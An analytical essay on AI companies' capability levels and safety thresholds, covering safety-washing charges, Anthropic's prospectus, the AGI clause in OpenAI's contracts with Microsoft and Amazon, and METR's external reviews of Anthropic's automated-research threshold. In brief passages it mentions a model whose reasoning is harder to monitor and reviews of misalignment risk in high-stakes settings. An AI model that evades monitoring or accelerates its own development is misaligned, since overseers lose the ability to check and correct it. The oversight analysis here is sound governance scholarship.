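Critics who say the same about safety thresholds call it safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, meaning that a company talks about safety to look responsible without changing much of what it does. In their view, a long policy about biological weapons reassures politicians, customers and job applicants, while the company keeps the right to rewrite it. (Some researchers use "safety-washing" more narrowly, for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.) Some critics call the frameworks corporate lobbying. They doubt that public pressure can enforce a framework against a company's business interests, and they expect laws based on one to be worse than laws that legislators draft independently.

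Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, after receiving credit for it for more than two years, which gives some support to the charge that capability levels are marketing. But a policy that was only for show would probably not have led to the filters that Karnofsky attributes to it, so the charge fits the promise to pause much better than it fits the safeguards.

The suspicion that companies use thresholds to advertise their models' power is harder to dismiss. In its launch post, OpenAI says that Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" in the same section where it reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also says that a model with these skills can help defenders find and fix weaknesses, and that it plans to loosen restrictions for organizations in a program called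 Daybreak, so the head of a security team could easily read "Critical" as a recommendation.

That label had drawbacks for OpenAI, however. The company had slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI also warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A firm that invented a Critical rating for publicity would make its own product worse, so the rating is more credible than Brockman's remark about AGI, which had no such drawbacks.

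### Anthropic's pitch to customers and investors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to large firms, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

This argument has some merit, but it applies to only part of what Anthropic means by safety. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't make things up. As a customer, it gains little from a threshold for help with biological weapons, which protects the public from other users. The safeguards might even inconvenience the bank if they blocked its harmless requests. Amodei's synergies are therefore a weak reason to expect the market to reward a company for keeping to its thresholds.

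In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. It presents this structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A lot of money depended on how investors took such statements. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion.

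Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus shows that Anthropic wants credit for a big mission but also wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". In his reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, presents most alignment problems as routine, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes the core business plan to be AI that improves AI, which means that Anthropic is selling investors much the same capability that it treats as a danger in its automated-research threshold.

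Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic doesn't fit the simplest version of the marketing charge, which is that the company talks about danger to seem powerful. If that were true, a share sale would be an obvious time to talk about danger more, but he found that Anthropic talked about it less. The company seems to change its pitch to suit the audience, telling customers that safety means reliability and investors that safety won't get in the way of the business.

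The risk section of the prospectus is more dramatic, warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This isn't good evidence of either candor or boasting, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". That warning seems to help Anthropic's side, because a stance that makes enemies is at least an unusual form of advertising, but it calls for the same caution.

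Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing offered little to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to the public. Safety frameworks and their accompanying reports already disclose some of these risks, but each company decides what to include in them, whereas securities law punishes false statements in a prospectus.

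### Do levels influence buyers and investors?

There is little evidence that capability levels bring in customers or capital, and the marketing argument would be much stronger if they clearly did. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, rated the quality of Anthropic's business 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI's 4.8. To show the strength of Anthropic's operations, it cited annualized revenue of $47 billion, an 80% share of business from enterprises, and more than a thousand customers worth over $1 million a year each. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on such customers.

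Buyers seem to care about performance and price. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by its standards. He blamed models that people disliked, problems with data retention and competition from Astra, which he called impressive. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that business customers will feel acute pressure from rising AI costs. Capability levels may also affect buyers' choices, but the effect would be hard to detect because a new label usually arrives with a better model. On the day Astra launched, customers learned about an "AGI era", a Critical rating and record scores.

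The best evidence that anyone responds to these policies concerns employees. People in the AI safety community recommended Anthropic to engineers because the company said it put safety first, and some people reportedly made career decisions based on the RSP. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a safety framework could be very valuable to a company even if no customer read it. If the company weakens its promises, some of the people with the most reason to feel misled are therefore its own employees.

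### Telling information from advertising

Defenders of capability levels can accept much of this and still think the levels are useful, because levels can help people plan without binding anyone. OpenAI's levels put agents after reasoners and before systems that help with invention, and that order has held up fairly well. A school or government that took the levels seriously in 2024 would have had some warning of what was coming.

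A claim can help sell something and still be true. Carmakers advertise good crash-test ratings, and buyers still learn something from them because an outside organization sets the test before the car arrives and publishes the bad results too. AI companies' capability levels can be judged in the same way, by whether the company fixed the test in advance, whether an outsider did the scoring, and whether the company ever admits that a model fell short.

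ARC Prize does well by these standards. It said beforehand what its test could not prove, and it reported that it had wrongly predicted AI would still need more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. Google DeepMind's researchers did fairly well in 2023, when they gave the leading chatbots, including Google's, a low rating. OpenAI's executives also admitted to staff in July 2024 that the company was still at Level 1.

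OpenAI's launch post for Astra mixes slogans with informative results. OpenAI opens it by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the post's own table shows Astra scoring 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also discloses that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which an advertisement would be unlikely to mention.

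Brockman's "AGI era" fails all three tests, but OpenAI could have made a similar claim that passed them. Before training Astra, it could have announced how many GDPval tasks a model would have to match or beat professionals on to count as AGI. An outside group could then have run the evaluation, and OpenAI could have published the score whatever it was. If Astra had met the threshold, that result would have been an even better advertisement for the company.

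## The case for and against AGI as a contract trigger

Nobody gained or lost money under a contract when OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era" in September 2026. For most of the previous seven years, a formal declaration that OpenAI had built AGI would have taken valuable rights away from Microsoft. The companies rewrote the terms several times, each time giving Microsoft more protection against such a declaration.

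### Why OpenAI wanted the clause

In 2019, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company to raise it. It wrote in a July announcement, which Willison quotes, that building a product "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion.

The "pre-AGI" limit let OpenAI take money from a profit-seeking company without promising it the technology that the nonprofit existed to build. Investors could earn capped returns on whatever came before AGI, but AGI itself would stay with OpenAI, whose nonprofit board would decide how to use it for the benefit of humanity. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board writing the investors a check for their capped return, dismissing them, and going back to running OpenAI for humanity. In his scenario, the investors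 have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms.

The clause could also be defended on safety grounds. A licensee with rights to AGI might put it into products even if OpenAI's board thought the system too dangerous to release. If Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, the board could withhold the system without breaking a contract.

The AGI trigger also helped two parties with different expectations reach a deal. An executive who thought AGI was decades away gave up almost nothing by leaving it out of the licence, while OpenAI kept what it cared about most. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls this "probably an easy concession to make at the time". If-then safety commitments are easy to sign early for the same reason, and in both cases problems arise once the level no longer seems remote.

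### Why Microsoft opposed it

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology just as that technology became most valuable. In May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. He defended Microsoft's position, telling the jury that the company could have lost its money and that he wanted to protect the investment, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

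He had also worried about depending on OpenAI. In an internal email from April 2022, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. Microsoft later built its Copilot assistant, its Bing search engine and a cloud service on OpenAI's models. After a declaration of AGI, it might have had to run them on aging models while OpenAI sold something much better.

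The complaint about risk is not very convincing on its own, since Microsoft knowingly signed a licence that excluded AGI and would presumably have had to pay more for one that included it. Microsoft had a better argument about how AGI would be declared. OpenAI's board would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, under a definition that nobody could test, and OpenAI would benefit if the board decided that it had. Nadella also seems sceptical of such declarations. According to Reuters, he dismissed AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real measure of success would be a world economy growing at 10%.

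### What a declaration would have changed

| Terms | What had to happen | What Microsoft would have lost | What Microsoft would have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence, exclusive from 2020 | OpenAI's board determines that it has built AGI | Rights to AGI and later technology | Probably its rights to earlier models |
| 2023 agreement | OpenAI develops systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft reportedly has to agree | The same | The same |
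| October 2025 agreement | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and its access to research methods if that had not already ended in 2030 | A licence to models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI |
| April 2026 agreement | AGI no longer matters | Nothing | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 and capped payments through 2030 |

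Outsiders know about these contracts mostly from announcements, testimony and press reports, which don't always agree. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's exclusive licence would expire once OpenAI achieved AGI, which suggests that Microsoft would have lost its rights to all of OpenAI's technology. But according to Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial, the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology developed after AGI. On that reading, Microsoft could have gone on selling products based on older models. This narrower reading better fits OpenAI's own wording, which offered "pre-AGI technologies".

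The 2023 agreement introduced a profit test called Sufficient AGI. According to investor documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This made sense as investor protection, though it was an odd definition of intelligence. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay the early investors everything OpenAI had promised them. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

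The word "ability" made the test much harder to apply. OpenAI didn't need to have earned the $100 billion, so someone would have had to forecast how much a system could earn, and over how many years. A system expected to make $10 billion a year would pass on a ten-year forecast but fail on a five-year one. Microsoft reportedly had to agree that OpenAI had met the test, and it had a strong incentive to prefer the lower forecast.

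It is also unclear whether the board kept its original power. If OpenAI could achieve AGI "only when" it passed the profit test, as The Information reported, the board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by applying the charter definition. The clause would have stayed in the contract, but Microsoft would have had something close to a veto.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on October 28, 2025, as part of the restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see or which definition of AGI it would apply. They also did not say that the panel could act before OpenAI declared AGI.

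Verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters put at about 20%. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop models and to models OpenAI built only for research or internal use. Those rights were due to expire in 2030 even without AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", and its cloud service, Azure, would keep the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until then.

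But Microsoft could still have sold OpenAI's most advanced models after the panel verified AGI, though it would have lost access to the methods for making the next ones. Its licence to models and products ran through 2032 and now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies also excluded model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models from their definition of research, so Microsoft's rights to these did not depend on the panel's decision.

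These terms abandoned most of the 2019 clause's purpose. OpenAI had meant to keep AGI from its investors, but Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, now had a licence to it. Piedmont Exedra reported that the restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. After October 2025, a declaration of AGI would mainly have determined how the two companies divided their revenue and trade secrets.

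Late in 2025, with this agreement in force, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much (quoted by Reuters). Neither company seems to have treated this as a declaration. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the Amazon deal didn't affect their own. They added that their contract's definition of AGI, which they didn't publish, and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

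Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped AGI from their financial terms. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology could do. Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud. The announcement doesn't cover research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has access to them until 2030.

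The deal freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights without requiring it to convince a panel that it had reached AGI, and gave Microsoft payments that a declaration of AGI could not cut short. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, also reads the new wording as the end of the AGI clause. One analyst she quotes saw the deal as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more, and another pointed to a general shift toward using several suppliers.

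The clause ended partly because OpenAI urgently wanted to sell through other clouds and Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal. The vague definition of AGI probably also contributed, because neither side could be confident of winning a dispute about it, and that made the clause easy to trade away.

### Amazon's $35 billion

The Amazon deal may have used AGI in the opposite way, to make an investor pay. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon would buy $15 billion of OpenAI's shares on March 31, 2026, and it committed to buy another $35 billion later. It could make the second purchase at any time, but would have to make it once OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first.

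Under the contract itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), OpenAI had two business days after a "Mandatory Funding Event" to notify Amazon, which then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon redacted the definition of this event before filing the document, so the public version does not show the milestone. Amazon gave the standard explanation that the omitted information is confidential and "not material", even though the event was the condition for a $35 billion payment. It also redacted a "Specified Event" that could delay the purchase or, in some circumstances, end the obligation.

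The idea that the milestone was AGI comes from the press. Shortly before the deal, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The companies were still negotiating, so the final terms may have differed. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) says the Financial Times also reported, after the signing, that OpenAI had to achieve AGI.

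On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but the statement doesn't rule one out. Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's exclusive rights did. The reported milestone would instead have triggered a $35 billion payment from Amazon.

If the milestone was AGI and the parties disagreed about whether OpenAI had reached it, a Delaware judge might have had to decide, and $35 billion would have depended on the ruling. The contract sends disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business cases without a jury. The visible parts of the contract don't mention an expert panel, though the redacted definition could have given the decision to someone else.

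That never happened. Amazon's quarterly report of April 30, which Calcbench quotes, still referred only to "specified milestones". On July 31, Amazon disclosed that it had paid the whole amount: $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. It gave no reason, and OpenAI had not gone public, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* notes.

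The best explanation is that Amazon chose to pay early. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had met neither condition. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI's April renegotiation with Microsoft had allowed Amazon's cloud business to work with OpenAI. The two installments also suggest the purchase was voluntary, because reaching the milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once.

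Amazon's obligation ended when it bought the last of the shares, so the milestone no longer has any effect. Amazon has still not disclosed what the milestone was. It spent $35 billion without waiting for the milestone to be met, apparently because access to OpenAI's products was reason enough.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In his first complaint, filed in 2024, Elon Musk tried to get a court to decide that AGI had already arrived. He argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, "is an A.G.I. algorithm, and hence expressly outside the scope" of Microsoft's licence (quoted in Siegler). He cited a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed early hints of general intelligence. If he was right, Microsoft's licence did not cover a model that it was already building into its products.

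Musk repeated the argument in a federal lawsuit. He asked the court to decide whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other "next generation large language models" were AGI, according to the extract in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. This was a fallback to his main argument, that the licence violated OpenAI's nonprofit mission and was void whatever GPT-4 could do.

The claim about GPT-4 was weak. GPT-4 clearly didn't meet the charter's definition of AGI, and Google DeepMind's researchers had rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging". Early hints of general intelligence fall far short of AGI on almost any definition.

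No court ever ruled on the question. Courthouse News reported that the judge found Musk's emails with OpenAI's founders did not amount to an express contract and dismissed his claim that OpenAI had broken one, but allowed a claim based on the parties' conduct to continue. In January 2026, she also sent to a jury the claim that OpenAI had broken its promise to operate as a charitable trust, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

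On May 18, after 11 days of testimony and arguments, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Fox Business, *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An appeal about a filing deadline won't establish whether GPT-4 was AGI, even if he wins.

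The lawsuit exposed a gap in the original contract, which gave the public no obvious way to object if OpenAI and Microsoft both preferred to carry on as before. OpenAI had kept AGI out of the licence for the benefit of humanity, but only OpenAI could determine that AGI had been reached, and only the two companies were parties to the contract. OpenAI's contract with Amazon states explicitly that nobody else can enforce it.

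### Triggers that an outsider can verify

When two companies sign a contract with a trigger, they may not know which of them it will favor. By the time the event is close, they usually do, and one of them wants it to have happened while the other doesn't. The contract therefore works best if someone with no stake in the outcome can tell whether the event has occurred. Even if both companies privately know that it has, a judge can't enforce the trigger unless one of them can prove it.

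Insurers learned the value of clear triggers from catastrophe bonds, which protect them against rare disasters. An insurer sells the bond to investors and pays them interest. If a specified kind of disaster happens before the bond matures, the insurer keeps some or all of the investors' money to pay its claims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back. Some of the early bonds had opaque terms, and Reuters reports that a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Insurers have since moved toward triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place, which both sides can check and which is measured by people with no stake in the payout.

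Companies that buy experimental drugs have a similar problem, because the seller is usually more optimistic than the buyer. The two sides often split the price into two payments, with the second due only if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug by a certain date. Approval involves complicated judgments about safety and effectiveness, but it is still a good trigger because the FDA makes those judgments under its own rules, for reasons unrelated to the contract, and the parties can easily find out what it decided.

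A trigger that is easy to verify can still miss what the parties care about, a problem insurers call basis risk. For example, if an insurer's own cover pays out only when wind at a weather station passes a set speed, a slow storm could flood a city and leave the insurer with huge claims and no payout. Anyone who writes a contract about AGI faces the same trade-off between a trigger that is easy to verify and one that tracks what the parties care about, and each version of the clause handled it differently.

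The charter definition is the closest to what OpenAI cared about but the hardest to verify. Reuters asks which people the system has to outperform, how to measure this before the system is in use, and how to put an economic value on many jobs. No government agency publishes answers to these questions. Honest experts could study the same system at length and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

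Accountants audit profits every year, so an auditor could have settled the matter if the profit test had required $100 billion in actual profits. But the companies reportedly used the ability to generate profits, which no auditor can certify. Either version would also have had large basis risk. OpenAI might reach $100 billion with a mediocre system that sold a lot of advertising, or it might build a system that outperformed every scientist and earn very little because rivals offered the same thing for less.

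The expert panel of October 2025 resembles the FDA approach, since it replaced an argument about AGI with the simple factual question of whether the panel had verified the declaration. This is a reasonable and common solution. For example, companies often let an independent accountant settle disputes about the price of a merger. A panel can give a final answer even when the definition is poor, and that answer may be all two companies need to determine who owns what.

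However, the FDA has published standards and long experience of applying them. The AGI panel would have made the first decision of its kind, using a definition that the public couldn't read. Its independence would also have depended on how the companies chose and paid its members. The panel's final decision could have ended the dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft, but it would have given everyone else little reason to believe that AGI had arrived.

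Nadella's suggested benchmark of 10% economic growth could be verified independently, because statistical agencies measure growth and have no stake in OpenAI's contracts. But the figures would arrive long after the technology, and they wouldn't show whose model had caused the growth. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to decide when one company's licence ends, though it is a sensible way to judge whether AI has transformed the economy.

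The same contracts contain several triggers that work well. Amazon had to buy its shares by the later of four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a planned listing and five business days after it publicly filed its registration statement. Anyone can check the filing date. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI wanted to limit Microsoft's use of OpenAI technology to build AGI, and the companies set the limit in computing power, which engineers can calculate. The April 2026 terms rely on calendar dates and a maximum dollar amount.

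Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's capability, and a calendar date doesn't measure it at all. The companies accepted the risk that these triggers wouldn't match actual capability in return for terms they could apply without arguing about intelligence.

OpenAI and Microsoft could have tried to make AGI itself verifiable by naming a test, a passing score and an outside organization to run it. But it is hard to choose a test that will still indicate AGI years later. Reuters, citing Stanford researchers, reports that advanced systems have already scored above the human average in visual reasoning, English comprehension and competition mathematics. If the companies had picked one of those tests in 2019, Microsoft might have lost its rights to a system that neither company would have called AGI.

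## Who decides that a level has been reached

From October 2025, the AGI clause gave an expert panel the power to confirm or reject any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people inside the company decide whether a model has reached a safety threshold. Outside evaluators can advise or criticize them but can't overrule them.

### The decision-makers at each company

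Anthropic gives the decision to two officers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report on how dangerous the company's models are and whether they have crossed any thresholds. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, both co-founders of the company, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They must promptly send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they don't normally need approval from either.

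Anthropic might argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

The trust consists of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is over the board, because it generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Since April 29, 2026, it has also been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trustees can therefore get a second opinion on a determination they doubt. They can't reverse it themselves, but they could elect directors who would put pressure on the chief executive.

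Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report unredacted, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. If a complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations that management can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, the plan for responding to a threshold goes to corporate governance bodies. The framework gives the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples, but an outsider can't tell from this which council would have the last word on a particular model.

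### What outside evaluators may see, publish and veto

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but it requires a full review only if the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the main outside check depends on the company's own determination. If it decides that a model falls just short, it needs a reviewer only if the trust asks for one.

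The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have relatives, partners or housemates there. Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, removing only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It then asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticize the company's reasoning, its conduct and its public redactions, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The two officers have already approved the report by the time the reviewers start, though Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

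In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

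METR's other work that autumn gave Anthropic more control over the text. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final wording. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions.

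METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to study the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The two reports METR published on November 5 came with a similar protection. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on what was removed. Such disclosure lets readers allow for missing evidence, which they can't do when a company has quietly edited a report.

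### Two years of progress in one

Both November reports dealt with Anthropic's automated-research threshold, the best-documented case of a disputed determination. A company can reach this threshold without building a model that replaces its researchers. Anthropic will also treat it as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has four parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
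- The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from factors such as extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

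Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example of a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A company progressing at double the rate would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. A researcher who can write the code for an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the computers to run it.

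The third condition is easy to meet, since automation only has to be a plausible cause. The first is much harder to determine because Anthropic has to measure "aggregate capabilities", choose a baseline and, if it relies on expectations, forecast models that don't exist yet. The company reworded the definition in July 2026 and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

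### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that it had become less confident in this rating, because its models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. A test that every new model passes can't show how much faster the models are improving, so the estimated pace of progress became more important.

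In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less reassuring. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

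In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

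That is weaker than saying Anthropic had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. Anthropic was also fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, although it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so Anthropic's determination in August was defensible. But its public wording was misleading. Readers of the public report could learn that the company was below the threshold, but not that a small change in method could have put it above.

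### METR's estimate for October

METR's second report covered a later period and drew on much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29. It held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

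Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Measure | Speed-up | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
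| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, covering only the uncertainty in each model's score |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others |
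| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Informal polls in which staff voted with emoji |

The last row measures something different from the others. If the staff were right, a twelvefold gain in personal productivity accompanied a roughly twofold gain in the pace of progress, which is why Anthropic's policy distinguishes between the two.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it was very unsure. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Even a much lower share might satisfy the policy's requirement that automation plausibly be a substantial cause.

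METR's estimate of 2 doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the estimate and the threshold use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace over the previous year and a half. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly for part of that time, the later increase would look larger than it was. The policy guards against this by also requiring double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, while METR estimated the current pace.

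*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a firmer view from Ajeya Cotra of METR. After reading her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, so the two views don't necessarily conflict.

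Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the confidential details could help competitors speed up their own work. Brinsa reports that McCandlish made the same argument on X, calling the details commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

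Mowshowitz thinks the published benchmark analysis is only the case METR was allowed to make, and infers that the hidden evidence is stronger. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together.

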